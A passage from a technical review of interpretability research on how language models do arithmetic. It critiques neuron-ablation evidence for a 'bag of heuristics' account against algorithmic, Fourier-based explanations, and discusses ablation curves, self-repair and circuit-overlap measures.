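| Operation | Prompts that satisfy the removed rule | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
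| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

Removing the neurons hurt performance more on the matching prompts in every operation, though the difference was much larger for addition than for multiplication. The number of removed neurons can't explain this difference, because it was the same for both groups of prompts.

The researchers report that accuracy on matching prompts fell by an average of 29 points, from a starting accuracy of 95%. This is puzzling, since a sample of correctly answered prompts should start at 100%. The model's average accuracy on all prompts is also 95%. If the sample did start at 100%, removing a rule lowered accuracy by 44 points on matching addition prompts and by 14 points on the others.

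The model still answered more than half of the matching prompts correctly. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons do not fire on every prompt that their rule covers, and several rules support each prompt, so the remaining rules can still produce the right answer. The failures among the other prompts are harder to explain, because the removed rule should not have been active there. Imprecise labels probably account for some of them. With a score of 0.6, up to 40% of a neuron's strongest prompts can lie outside the rule. Removing the rule "5 as tens digit" also removes neuron 9208, which may contribute to results such as 260.

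In the second experiment, the researchers listed the rules that a prompt's operands and correct answer satisfy, then removed the neurons with the highest scores for those rules. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons, chosen at random from the neurons for rules that the prompt does not satisfy. The targeted removal lowered accuracy far more than the control in all four models. The labels therefore contain information about which neurons the model needs for a particular prompt, despite the loose threshold.

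### Rules during training

Llama's training checkpoints are not public, so Nikankin and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B to find out when the rules develop. They examined checkpoints every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000, the first with what they considered good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000. The share of final rule neurons that already had their final label grew gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that already had their final label accounted on average for 79% of what all the rule neurons of that checkpoint contributed to performance.

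Nikankin and colleagues also repeated the second removal experiment at every checkpoint, with 50 correctly answered prompts per operation. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero each time, while removing randomly chosen rule neurons did much less damage. On their project page, they conclude that another, algorithm-based mechanism is unlikely to have existed during training.

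This conclusion depends on the same inference as the original removal experiments, so it can't independently support that inference. It also comes from a model that gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right at the end of its training. Few people would expect such a model to have a general algorithm for subtraction, so its absence is weak evidence about Llama-3-8B. The results don't cover the first 23,000 steps, in which the model acquired most of the arithmetic it had at that point.

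### Where the model goes wrong by itself

An ensemble should fail on sums that too few rules cover. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues sampled 50 prompts that Llama-3-8B answers correctly and 50 that it answers incorrectly, and counted the neurons whose rules each prompt satisfies. The prompts it answers incorrectly had more such neurons on average, the opposite of what we would expect if the errors came from too few rules applying.

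They then added up all the rule neurons' contributions to the correct answer's logit on each prompt. The total was slightly higher for the prompts the model got right. They concluded that the model fails because its rules promote the correct answer too weakly, not because it lacks rules.

The evidence for this is weak. The difference was small, and the two random samples may also have differed in operation or operand size. More importantly, the analysis measured only the support for the correct number, while the answer depends on how that number's logit compares with the logits of other numbers. The model can give strong support to 85 and still fail if it gives more to 75. An algorithm that runs imprecisely would also give weaker support to the right answer when it fails, so the result does not favour an ensemble over a single algorithm. The neuron count is mild evidence against the simplest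 kind of ensemble, in which accuracy depends on how many rules apply.

### How a shared calculation can fail selectively

Selective damage is partly expected from how the neurons are labelled. Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes only what that neuron adds to the residual stream, so it has no effect on prompts where the neuron was already inactive. The labels come from the prompts on which a neuron is most active or contributes most to the correct answer, so removing the neuron will tend to hurt performance on those prompts most, whatever the neurons compute together. The experiments do show that the rest of the network does not make up for the loss, which could not be inferred from the labels alone.

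The control in the second experiment has a similar weakness, because neurons for unrelated rules are often inactive on the prompt being tested. A stricter control would remove unrelated neurons that are as active on that prompt as the matching ones.

A neuron that seems to follow the rule "result ends in 5" can also be one part of a Fourier algorithm, which calculates with positions on circles as the Clock does. To handle the last digit of a sum s, such an algorithm needs to give each candidate answer c a logit proportional to cos(2π(s−c)/10). Ten neurons can do this, one for each last digit d. Let neuron d have the activation

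h_d = max(0, cos(2π(s−d)/10))

and let it add h_d·cos(2π(c−d)/10) to the logit of c. For every sum s, the ten contributions add up to exactly 2.5·cos(2π(s−c)/10). The ten neurons therefore compute the same quantity in the same way for every input, as a single algorithm requires.

The labelling procedure would nevertheless give neuron 5 a perfect score for "result ends in 5", because it contributes most to the correct answer on exactly those sums. With all ten neurons in place, the right last digit leads the nearest wrong one by 0.48. Removing neuron 5 changes this lead as follows:

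| Last digit of the sum | Activation of neuron 5 | Lead after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0.48 |

The lead falls by 0.19 on sums that end in 5 and by an average of 0.13 on all other sums. Comparing only these two averages would show more damage on the matching sums and some on the rest, as Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B. Only a breakdown by last digit would show that the lead falls most on sums ending in 4 and 6, which are now close to being answered with a last digit of 3 or 7. Removing a separate rule for results ending in 5 would not affect those sums.

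### A sharper prediction

The two explanations differ more clearly in how answers go wrong. Removing a rule from an ensemble should mainly damage answers to the inputs that rule covers, whereas removing part of a shared algorithm should damage the same aspect of every answer. Without the ten neurons above, for example, a model could still place 47+38 in the eighties and 226+17 in the 240s but would have to guess the last digit of both.

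Even this prediction can mislead, because an ensemble with a separate rule for each of the ten last digits would also lose the last digit of every answer if researchers removed all ten rules at once. They would therefore also need to remove the neurons one digit at a time and check whether the damage spreads to neighbouring digits, as in the table, or stays within the rule.

The published results of Nikankin and colleagues do not allow this check. They report how often the answers remained correct, averaged separately over the prompts that match a rule and those that don't. But they leave out what the model answered instead and how the errors were distributed among the non-matching prompts, so their figures are compatible with both explanations.

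Other researchers have described neurons of the same kind in more algorithmic terms. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the ones and tens digits of a sum, and notes that Nikankin and colleagues had already found these features. Column addition computes the ones digit, but a rule for results ending in 5 also requires some of that information.

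Feucht and colleagues did report which wrong answers became more likely in a small removal experiment. They zeroed two neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that distinguish odd from even sums, then tested the model on questions such as which month comes six months after August. Probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. A shared algorithm should fail this way when it loses its parity component. However, one of the neurons fires only when both numbers are even, so the pair does not respond to all inputs in the same way.

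### Swapping one digit of the answer

The closest published test of the sharper prediction swaps activations instead of removing them. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) sorted the MLP neurons in the later layers of Llama-3-8B into groups for the units, tens and hundreds digits. They put a neuron in the units group if its activation depended reliably on which two units digits the model had to add, such as 7 and 1, and formed the other groups the same way.

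They then ran the model on one sum while a single group took its activations from another sum. For example, 347+231 makes 578 and 261+512 makes 773. If the units group controls only the last digit, moving its activations from the second sum to the first should produce 573. The results for 200 pairs of additions were:

| Swapped group | Rise in probability of the predicted answer | Pairs in which the model gave that answer |
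|---|---|---|
| Units | 31 points | 51% |
| Tens | 23 points | 33% |
| Hundreds | 46 points | 68.5% |

Most other combinations of digits gained little probability. The main exception was that swapping the units group also added about 11 points to the probability of an answer with both the units and tens digits from the second sum.

These swaps changed the same aspect of many different sums, as swapping part of a shared algorithm should. But the groups were very large. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of them. The researchers also chose the cut-off for group membership that gave the best results. A group that contains every neuron sensitive to the last digit would also contain all of an ensemble's last-digit rules, so swapping the group would change the last digit of any sum. The experiment therefore shows that much of the computation is organised by digit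 position, but not that one procedure produces each digit.

None of these pairs involved a carry, so Baeumel and colleagues tested carries separately. They moved the units activations from 347+415, which makes 762 and carries a 1, into 347+231, which makes 578. The answer that gained most was 572, which has the new last digit but no carry; with the carry it would be 582. The units group apparently passes on the digit without its carry. If Llama-3-8B uses column addition, other components must handle the carries.

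Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the rules in the bag of heuristics may be fragments of these digit groups. In a small inspection of the highest-scoring neurons, they found a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group and one for even results in the units group. They call this evidence preliminary. If the pattern holds more widely, it will count against the claim that the rules are unrelated, but not necessarily against the claim that the model adds up partial rules.

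Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found do not fit well into groups based on single digits or on periods such as 2, 5 and 10. In subtraction, neuron 1647 in layer 29 responds to results divisible by 8, a property that depends on all three digits. The numbers it promotes most include 192, 384 and 576. In reply to earlier work, Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but regard them as only part of the mechanism, because many other kinds of features and rules also contribute. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Fourier features explain everything, but it does not settle whether the neurons that do share a period work as separate rules or as one calculation.

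### Prompts that the experiments leave out

Both removal experiments used only prompts that the model had answered correctly. This filter reduces noise, but it excludes the sums that would reveal gaps in an ensemble. With this filter, removing neurons can only lower accuracy, so the experiments could not detect wrong answers that the removal might have corrected. For subtraction in Pythia-6.9B, the filter leaves just 4% of the prompts, and these may be unusually easy. Naganna and colleagues used the same filter and the same threshold of 0.6 in three Llama-3 models, so their agreement with the original labels does not test either choice.

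The restriction to single-token numbers matters too. Nikankin and colleagues point out that people do arithmetic by splitting numbers into digits, and that models which process one digit at a time might lead to different conclusions. Baeumel and colleagues examined such a model, Gemma 2 9B. Given 347+231, it first has to produce only the 5 of 578. At that step, 70–90% of the MLP neurons in the later layers belonged to the hundreds group, and the researchers found no units group. Removing neurons at that step would test how the model finds the first digit, and researchers would have to repeat the experiment at each later step to test the rest of the sum.

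## Removing components by degrees: what ablation curves can show

Removing all the neurons of a rule at once gives a single before-and-after comparison. An ablation curve, also called a dose-response curve, shows performance at the levels in between. Researchers remove more and more components and plot performance against the number removed, or they turn down the activations of a fixed set of components in small steps. They can also keep only a chosen number of components and remove the rest, as Naganna and colleagues did for sums written as symbols, text and code.

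Performance can mean accuracy or the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other answer. The model's top answer is correct when the margin is above zero. The margin is a safer measure than the correct answer's logit alone, because removing components shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step then scales up all the logits together. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that in raw logits, removing the components that supported a prediction in GPT-2 could seem to strengthen it.

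As components are removed, a single algorithm will collapse early and an ensemble will decline slowly only if the model has just one copy of the algorithm and the ensemble gives the correct answer more votes than it needs. Many people would expect this pattern because column addition can't work without its carry step, while each rule in an ensemble contributes only a little.

### Redundancy hides the difference

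Suppose an algorithm has four necessary steps, each carried out by one component, and researchers remove every component with probability 0.5. All four steps survive with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.06. Now suppose that each step has five interchangeable copies. A step fails only if it loses all five, so the algorithm survives with probability

(1 − 0.5⁵)⁴ = 0.88

Compare this with an ensemble of 21 equal voters that needs any 8 of them to get the right answer. If C(21,k) is the number of ways to choose k surviving voters, the ensemble survives with probability

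[C(21,8) + C(21,9) + … + C(21,21)] / 2²¹ = 0.91

Repeating the calculation for other amounts of removal gives the whole curve. The last column is for an ensemble with less redundancy, which needs 15 of its 21 voters.

| Share removed | Algorithm, one copy | Algorithm, five copies | Ensemble, 8 of 21 needed | Ensemble, 15 of 21 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
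| 50% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.28 | <0.01 |

If a model still works after losing half its components, the result favours the 8-of-21 ensemble over the one-copy algorithm by a likelihood ratio of about 15, but over the five-copy algorithm by only 1.03. At 70% removal, the five-copy algorithm is more likely to survive than the 8-of-21 ensemble. At 50% removal, the 15-of-21 ensemble is even less likely to survive than the one-copy algorithm. A slow decline therefore shows that the model has spare capacity, whichever mechanism it uses.

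This kind of redundancy is realistic. In a small model with the GPT-2 architecture, Oskin searched for sets of components that could produce a given next-token prediction on ordinary text with everything else at that position set to zero. The median set had eight of the model's 46,080 components. Oskin then repeated the search from a random starting point. In about a fifth of the cases where both searches succeeded, the two sets had no components in common, so the model often has more than one way to produce the same prediction.

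### Averages change the shape of the curve

Even without redundancy, an average over many sums can hide how each one fails. If ten sums fail abruptly, the first after 5 removals, the second after 15, and so on up to 95, average accuracy falls from 100% to zero in steps of 10 percentage points, although no individual sum declines gradually.

Accuracy can also collapse suddenly when components contribute like independent votes. Suppose ten sums each have a margin of 4.5 logits, and each removal lowers every margin by 1. Support for every answer declines steadily, but accuracy stays at 100% through four removals and drops to zero at the fifth. Someone who plotted only accuracy might wrongly infer a broken algorithm.

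Averaging over random removals similarly smooths the curve. Each random draw leaves the one-copy algorithm either intact or broken, so the gradual decline from 0.66 to 0.06 appears only when researchers average many draws.

Feucht and colleagues tested addition in Llama-3.1-8B after setting all neurons in one MLP layer to zero, except for the 28 they had identified as addition neurons. Accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. Most of the errors involved larger numbers, and the researchers suspect that they had left out neurons with longer periods. The 86% average alone can't distinguish this pattern from mild damage spread evenly across all the problems.

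### Three curves for one behaviour

If the shape of the curve revealed the type of mechanism, models that do a task the same way should have similar curves. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, compared the curves of three models on induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence. After "A B … A", the model should predict B. Xu measured how strongly each head attends to the token after the first A, relative to uniform attention, then removed all heads above a threshold on this measure and lowered the threshold step by step.

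| Model | Initial accuracy | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% after 2 heads, then almost flat |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | close to zero after 3 heads, zero after 4 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% after 3 heads, 0.05% after 6, zero after 11 |

Xu concludes that the three models perform the same task but concentrate it to different degrees, from two highly specialised heads in OLMo to six or more in Pythia. If a researcher took steep curves as a sign of an algorithm and gentler ones as a sign of an ensemble, they would classify the models differently, even though Xu selected all the heads by the same attention pattern.

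However, the differences between the curves depend on very few answers. The test contained 2,000 sequences, so OLMo's initial accuracy represents 20 correct answers, and Pythia fell from five correct answers with three heads removed to one with six removed. Also, the horizontal axis shows a threshold, so equal steps along it don't remove equal numbers of heads.

As a control, Xu also removed equally many random other heads from the same layers. This raised accuracy slightly in Pythia, to 4.40%, and more than doubled it in OLMo, to 2.20%, but lowered it in OLMoE from 4.80% to 1.30%. Removing random heads thus reproduced nearly three quarters of the OLMoE effect, perhaps because, as Xu suggests, those layers contain many other heads with related functions. OLMoE's steep curve is therefore much weaker evidence about the selected heads than it would appear without the control.

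### How strong is a removal?

Setting a component to zero sounds like the same operation on every input, but its strength varies. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a scale for measuring it. They tested whether models judge factual statements as true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted. If a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with a value v is then a dose of

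λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, −1 replaces it with the neuron's value on the partner statement, and 0 sets it halfway between the two.

Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is more than a full reversal, and +2 on the false one, which exaggerates the neuron's original signal instead of removing it. Replacing activations with an average over many prompts gives a dose near 0 in the average case, but can give a very large dose to a pair with little contrast. Researchers don't control the dose when they use these standard methods, so they may plot many sums at the same point on a curve even though the removal was weak for some and extreme for others.

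Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a related result. Patching changes the output by the difference between a component's contributions on two inputs, while ablation changes it by the component's whole contribution on one input. The two methods can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a component matters. Suppose two components each contribute 3 on a true statement and 1 on a false one, and the rest of the network contributes −2.5. The model answers "true" if the total is positive. The totals are 3.5 and −0.5, so both answers are right. Patching either component from the true statement into the false one raises the total from −0.5 to 1.5, which changes the answer. Ablating either component leaves totals of 0.5 on the true statement and −1.5 on the false one, so both answers stay the same.

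A dose scale for arithmetic would move a component's activation gradually from its value on one sum, such as 47+38, to its value on another, such as 47+33. The choice of sums matters if the model represents last digits on a circle of period 10. The answers here, 85 and 80, end in 5 and 0, which lie opposite each other, so the midpoint is the centre of the circle, where no digit lies. If the second sum were 47+37, the answers would be 85 and 84, and the midpoint would be close to the circle. For groups of neurons that represent a number together, intermediate doses are therefore more realistic when the two answers are neighbours on the circle.

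### Self-repair

Later components often offset part of the damage from an ablation, an effect researchers call self-repair. In Oskin's experiments, removing the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a prediction lowered its logit by only 42% to 50% of their combined contributions, because the remaining components made up the rest. Self-repair flattens an ablation curve even when the removed components did essential work.

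In a much-studied task, GPT-2 small has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads normally write the name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin between the two names, initially 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

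Gong and colleagues describe such backups as dormant until the primary heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components were already working against the primary ones in the intact model. To test this, they first identified one or two neurons in each of four open models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the true/false verdict. They then changed the dose of these neurons and measured the contribution E of later components to the verdict. A backup that switches on only after a loss should stay at its resting level down to some dose and then rise. A component that responds in proportion should instead follow a straight line:

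E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution at dose 0, and the slope γ measures how strongly the component depends on the primary neurons. The researchers tested 81 downstream directions, mostly the outputs of single neurons, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so the component opposed the verdict less as the primary signal weakened. They call these components counterweights. One in Gemma went from lowering the verdict's margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9.

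The lines, fitted at three doses, also predicted the effects of intermediate doses fairly well, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variance depending on the model. They hold only for doses between −1 and +1, because the response levels off beyond a full reversal. The researchers selected the 81 directions for their connection to words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportion of counterweights among them is weak evidence about the model as a whole. In GPT-2 small, on the two-name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

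A counterweight and a dormant backup would produce ablation curves with different shapes. Suppose that moving a neuron from dose +1 to dose 0 lowers the margin by 4, and a counterweight restores 1. The margin then falls by 3 in total and by 1.5 at the halfway dose, so the curve is less steep than it would be without the counterweight, but still straight. With a dormant backup, the curve would fall steeply at first and bend where the backup becomes active. A single complete removal can't distinguish between the two. Neither shape shows whether the network uses one algorithm or an ensemble of shortcuts, since a network of either kind could also contain counterweights or backups.

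### Removing more can do less damage

An ablation curve can also rise. When Oskin removed components from a small model in order of their contribution, a larger removal restored the answer that a smaller one had changed on 11% to 28% of predictions. The median fall in the margin still grew with every larger removal, so the median curve alone would not have revealed these exceptions. They probably occur because some components support the predicted token while others oppose it. Across 18 models, Oskin found that contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour, so removing one more component can weaken a rival answer more than the correct one.

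Removing components can also raise arithmetic accuracy. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that removing selected attention heads raised accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems from 70.4% to 83.5% in SmolLM3, from 68.0% to 74.3% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and from 89.5% to 90.9% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The researchers had searched for heads whose removal would help, so these gains don't show what a typical removal does. Because removal can correct errors, researchers should also test sums that the intact model gets wrong, which the prompt-specific removals in Llama-3-8B left out.

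When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the activations of their digit groups in Llama-3-8B, extending the swap from layers 15–24 to layers 15–28 had no significant additional effect. A flat stretch of the curve like this could mean that the later neurons are redundant or that the earlier ones have already determined the digit.

### Joint removals

Researchers can look for redundancy directly by removing components separately and then together. If D is the resulting fall in the margin, the interaction between components A and B is

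I(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

Suppose that losing a necessary step lowers the margin by 4, while losing one vote in an ensemble lowers it by 1:

| Relationship between A and B | D(A) | D(B) | D(A and B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two necessary steps | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Two copies of one step | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Two independent votes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The interaction distinguishes three arrangements that may have similar curves, but it has to be calculated from the margin, because accuracy can show an interaction where none exists. If the initial margin is 1.5, removing either vote alone leaves the answer correct, and removing both makes it wrong. Accuracy would follow the same pattern with two copies of one step, even though the two votes' effects on the margin are exactly additive.

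This complicates the interpretation of another of Xu's experiments. A model with 51 million parameters had to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text, and four heads in its first layer were important for this. Removing each one alone lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 83.1%, 80.7%, 77.2% and 59.6%. These losses add up to 36.6 percentage points, but removing all four together lowered accuracy by 69.2 points, to 15.1%. Removing four other heads from the same layer made almost no difference. Xu calls the four important heads redundant. That may be right, but heads that contribute independently could produce the same accuracies if most answers had enough margin to stay correct after the removal of one head.

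Testing pairs of components is also not enough when a step has many copies. With five copies, removing any four or fewer has no effect. Testing every subset quickly becomes impractical, so Gong and colleagues first remove a known set of components, then measure how much this increases the effect of removing each other component. The increase combines the interactions of every order between that component and the removed set, and serves as a graded score for the component's role as a backup.

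In GPT-2 small, the method ranked the eight known backups well above most other heads. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. As a control, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth, in the damage they caused and in how far they shifted the model's output. Removing these sets first, instead of the primary heads, gave a score of 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

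Interactions between components still aren't enough to distinguish an algorithm from an ensemble. Two neurons in a Fourier algorithm may each add their own part to the same logit, in which case they don't interact, just like two independent rules. An ensemble may also contain a backup for an important rule, and the rule and its backup would then interact.

### A curve for every sum

Researchers can distinguish the two mechanisms in the worked example, despite their redundancy, by recording which sums fail together. After half the components are removed, the five-copy algorithm and the 8-of-21 ensemble have almost the same average success, 0.88 and 0.91. But all sums depend on the same four steps in the algorithm, so every sum is correct in 88% of random draws and every sum fails in the other 12%. If each sum in the ensemble has its own 21 voters, nearly every draw leaves about 91% of the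 sums correct, and different sums fail in different draws.

The contrast would be weaker in a real model. In an ensemble, many sums share rules, so their failures would partly coincide. A damaged algorithm might fail first on the sums that started with small margins. To allow for these effects, researchers could plot the margin of each sum separately, repeat the removals in many random orders, and compare sums with similar initial margins. The sums that fail together should then share either a step of the algorithm, such as the carry, or a rule of the ensemble, such as the one for results from 80 to 89.

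Such an experiment would also need the safeguards from the studies above: random controls from the same layers that are about as active on each sum as the components being tested, doses calibrated on pairs of sums, and joint removals measured by the margin. No published study of arithmetic appears to combine them.

The closest study is *Slaying the Hydra* by Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), which includes two-digit addition among five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For questions such as "How much is 27 plus 64?", they replaced the activations of between 1 and about 25 of the most important attention heads with activations from a question with different operands. They then plotted how much the gap between the logits of the correct answer and an incorrect one shrank, relative to how much it shrank when they replaced all the heads. A second curve subtracts the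 damage that replacing the same heads causes on other tasks, so that heads with a general function don't look specific to addition.

They chose the heads by testing them in sets, so their ranking accounts for interactions. They can also hold later heads at their original values to block self-repair. In the two-name example, this raised the primary heads' score from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered the backups' score from 0.74 to 0.60. But blocking self-repair did not generally improve the rankings, and in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B it lowered all three evaluation scores.

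Their addition curves average over prompts and cover only attention heads. Addition would collapse without the operand heads whether the model used one algorithm or an ensemble of shortcuts, so a steep curve for heads can't distinguish the two. An experiment would have to remove neurons in the later MLPs for one sum at a time to find out whether different sums depend on the same steps.

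## Comparing the circuits found for individual sums

The removal experiments start with a set of components and measure which sums depend on it. Researchers can also start with a single sum, find the components the model needs for it, and repeat the search for other sums. The model would seem to use a single algorithm if it needs the same components for sums such as 47+38 and 26+17, and an ensemble of shortcuts if it needs different components for every sum.

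### Extracting a circuit and scoring the overlap

Patching every neuron separately for every sum would take too long, so automatic methods estimate the effect of each patch. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, pair each sum x with a partner x′, another sum in the same format. For a unit with activation a, which can be an attention head, an MLP block or a neuron, the basic estimate is

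score = (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂L/∂a

L is the log-probability of the correct answer to x, and the derivative measures how sensitive L is to a small change in the activation. The score therefore approximates how much L would change if the unit took its activation from the partner. A derivative at one point can be misleading, so their main method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages it over five points between the two inputs. The circuit C_i for input i consists of the K% of units with the highest scores.

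The circuit found for a sum can depend on which partner it is compared with. Suppose a neuron is equally active for every result from 80 to 89. If the partner of 47+38 is 47+33, which makes 80, the neuron has the same activation on both sums and gets a score of zero. If the partner is 12+31, which makes 43, the neuron can get a high score.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits A and B:

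J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Two circuits of 100 neurons that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or about 0.33.

To compare many circuits at once, Li and Subramani collect the units that appear in at least P% of them into a set S_P. They then calculate how much of an average circuit this set covers:

Reuse@P = average over i of |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

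If every circuit has 100 units and 60 of them always come from S_P, reuse is 60%.

### Why overlap does not translate directly into a mechanism

A single algorithm can produce circuits that do not overlap for different sums. In the ten-neuron Fourier algorithm for the last digit of a sum, each neuron is active for five neighbouring digits. Sums that end in 5 activate neurons 3 to 7, and sums that end in 6 activate neurons 4 to 8. If a circuit consists of the active neurons, these two circuits have a Jaccard index of 4/6 = 0.67. Sums that end in 0 activate neurons 8, 9, 0, 1 and 2, so their circuit shares no neurons with the circuit for sums that end in 5, although all ten neurons carry out one calculation.

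Reuse is just as unreliable here. If all last digits are equally common, each neuron appears in exactly half of the circuits. S_50 then contains all ten neurons, so reuse is 100%, but S_51 is empty, so reuse is zero.

An ensemble can also produce the same circuit for every sum, if all of its rules are neurons in the same few MLP blocks and the circuit's units are whole blocks.

### Blocks give one verdict and neurons the other

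Li and Subramani extracted circuits for 1,000 inputs on each of six tasks, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition of two-digit numbers, Boolean logic, the two-name task and three sets of multiple-choice questions. With K = 10% and P = 50%, median reuse was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons. RelP, which calculates the scores by different rules, gave 78.4% and 4.5%. Under the simple interpretation, the same models use one mechanism when the units are attention heads and MLP blocks, but many when the units are neurons.

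The high figure is partly due to the small number of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and blocks, so its circuits have 24 units. On addition, an average of 23.7 of these units were MLP blocks, out of 26 in the model. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 blocks share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least about 0.85. High reuse in this model therefore shows little more than that the circuit for each sum includes nearly every MLP block.

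The low figure depends heavily on the size of the circuits. A tenth of Gemma's neurons is about 24,000, and most of these may have little to do with addition. About 850 neurons, or 0.4% of the total, appear in at least half of the addition circuits, and reuse on addition is 4%. When Li and Subramani set these 850 neurons to zero, the model lost all of its accuracy on addition. Removing the groups found for other tasks had a much smaller effect. The sums therefore depend on some of the same neurons, even though these make up a small part of each circuit.

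Finding neurons that are necessary for every sum doesn't show whether the model uses one algorithm or an ensemble of shortcuts, because an ensemble might also have such neurons. For example, some neurons might indicate that the next token should be a number, or amplify whichever answer has the most support.

For Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also used a third kind of unit. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes the residual stream as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. On the same sums, reuse varied as follows:

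| Unit | Number in the model | Reuse on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 234 | 91% or more |
| Autoencoder features | 425,984 | 41% |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 4% |

Addition was the only task with such a large difference between features and neurons. Part of the difference comes from circuit size, because the researchers took the top 10% of only the features that had received a score, leaving about 1,000 to 3,000 per sum. The top 1% of neurons is a similarly sized circuit of about 2,400. According to the sizes Li and Subramani report, 348 neurons appear in at least half of these smaller circuits, so reuse must be between 7% and 15%. Features still recur more often than neurons, but the gap is narrower than in the table.

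Addition was also an exception when the researchers compared tasks. Removing the blocks and heads found for one task usually damaged other tasks about as much. To look for task-specific components, they took the components that appeared in every circuit for one task and excluded those that were also in the other task's circuit. When they ablated the components left for addition, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. The models therefore have components that matter mainly for addition, as expected under both explanations.

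The two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, often disagree about which components belong in a circuit. Their circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 at the level of heads and blocks, while circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56 when both came from EAP-IG. At the neuron level, the methods agreed best on addition, but the index was still only 0.32 to 0.43.

A circuit can also be reused across sums before the model has learned to add. Li and Subramani tracked the heads and blocks of OLMo-2-1B through its training and found the highest reuse within the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was close to chance on addition. Reuse on addition at P = 95% then fell to between 7% and 19% for most of the main training. Accuracy rose from 2% to 37% only in the final phase, which used specially selected training data.

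### Repeated searches for the same circuit also differ

Low overlap between the circuits for two groups of inputs is evidence of different mechanisms only if the circuits from two searches on the same group would overlap more. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this on a copying task, in which the model has to predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They divided the vocabulary into four groups by how often each word occurred in the training data and added a mixed group. Copying requires the same operation for rare and common words, so any difference between their circuits should not reflect a difference in the task.

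ACDC removed the connections between heads and MLP blocks that barely affected the model's output. Each search used 1,050 sequences, so each circuit is for a group of inputs rather than a single input. Five models, five groups and three independent samples per group gave 75 circuits.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same group | Overlap, different groups | Accuracy on own group | Accuracy on other groups |
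|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, circuits for different groups had an overlap of 0.366, only slightly less than the 0.385 between circuits from two searches on the same group, so the low overlap is weak evidence of specialisation. The difference was statistically reliable in every model but never exceeded 0.032. The circuits also worked almost as well on other groups as on their own. On new samples from their own group, circuits kept between 99% and 102% of their accuracy, although in the largest model only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three searches.

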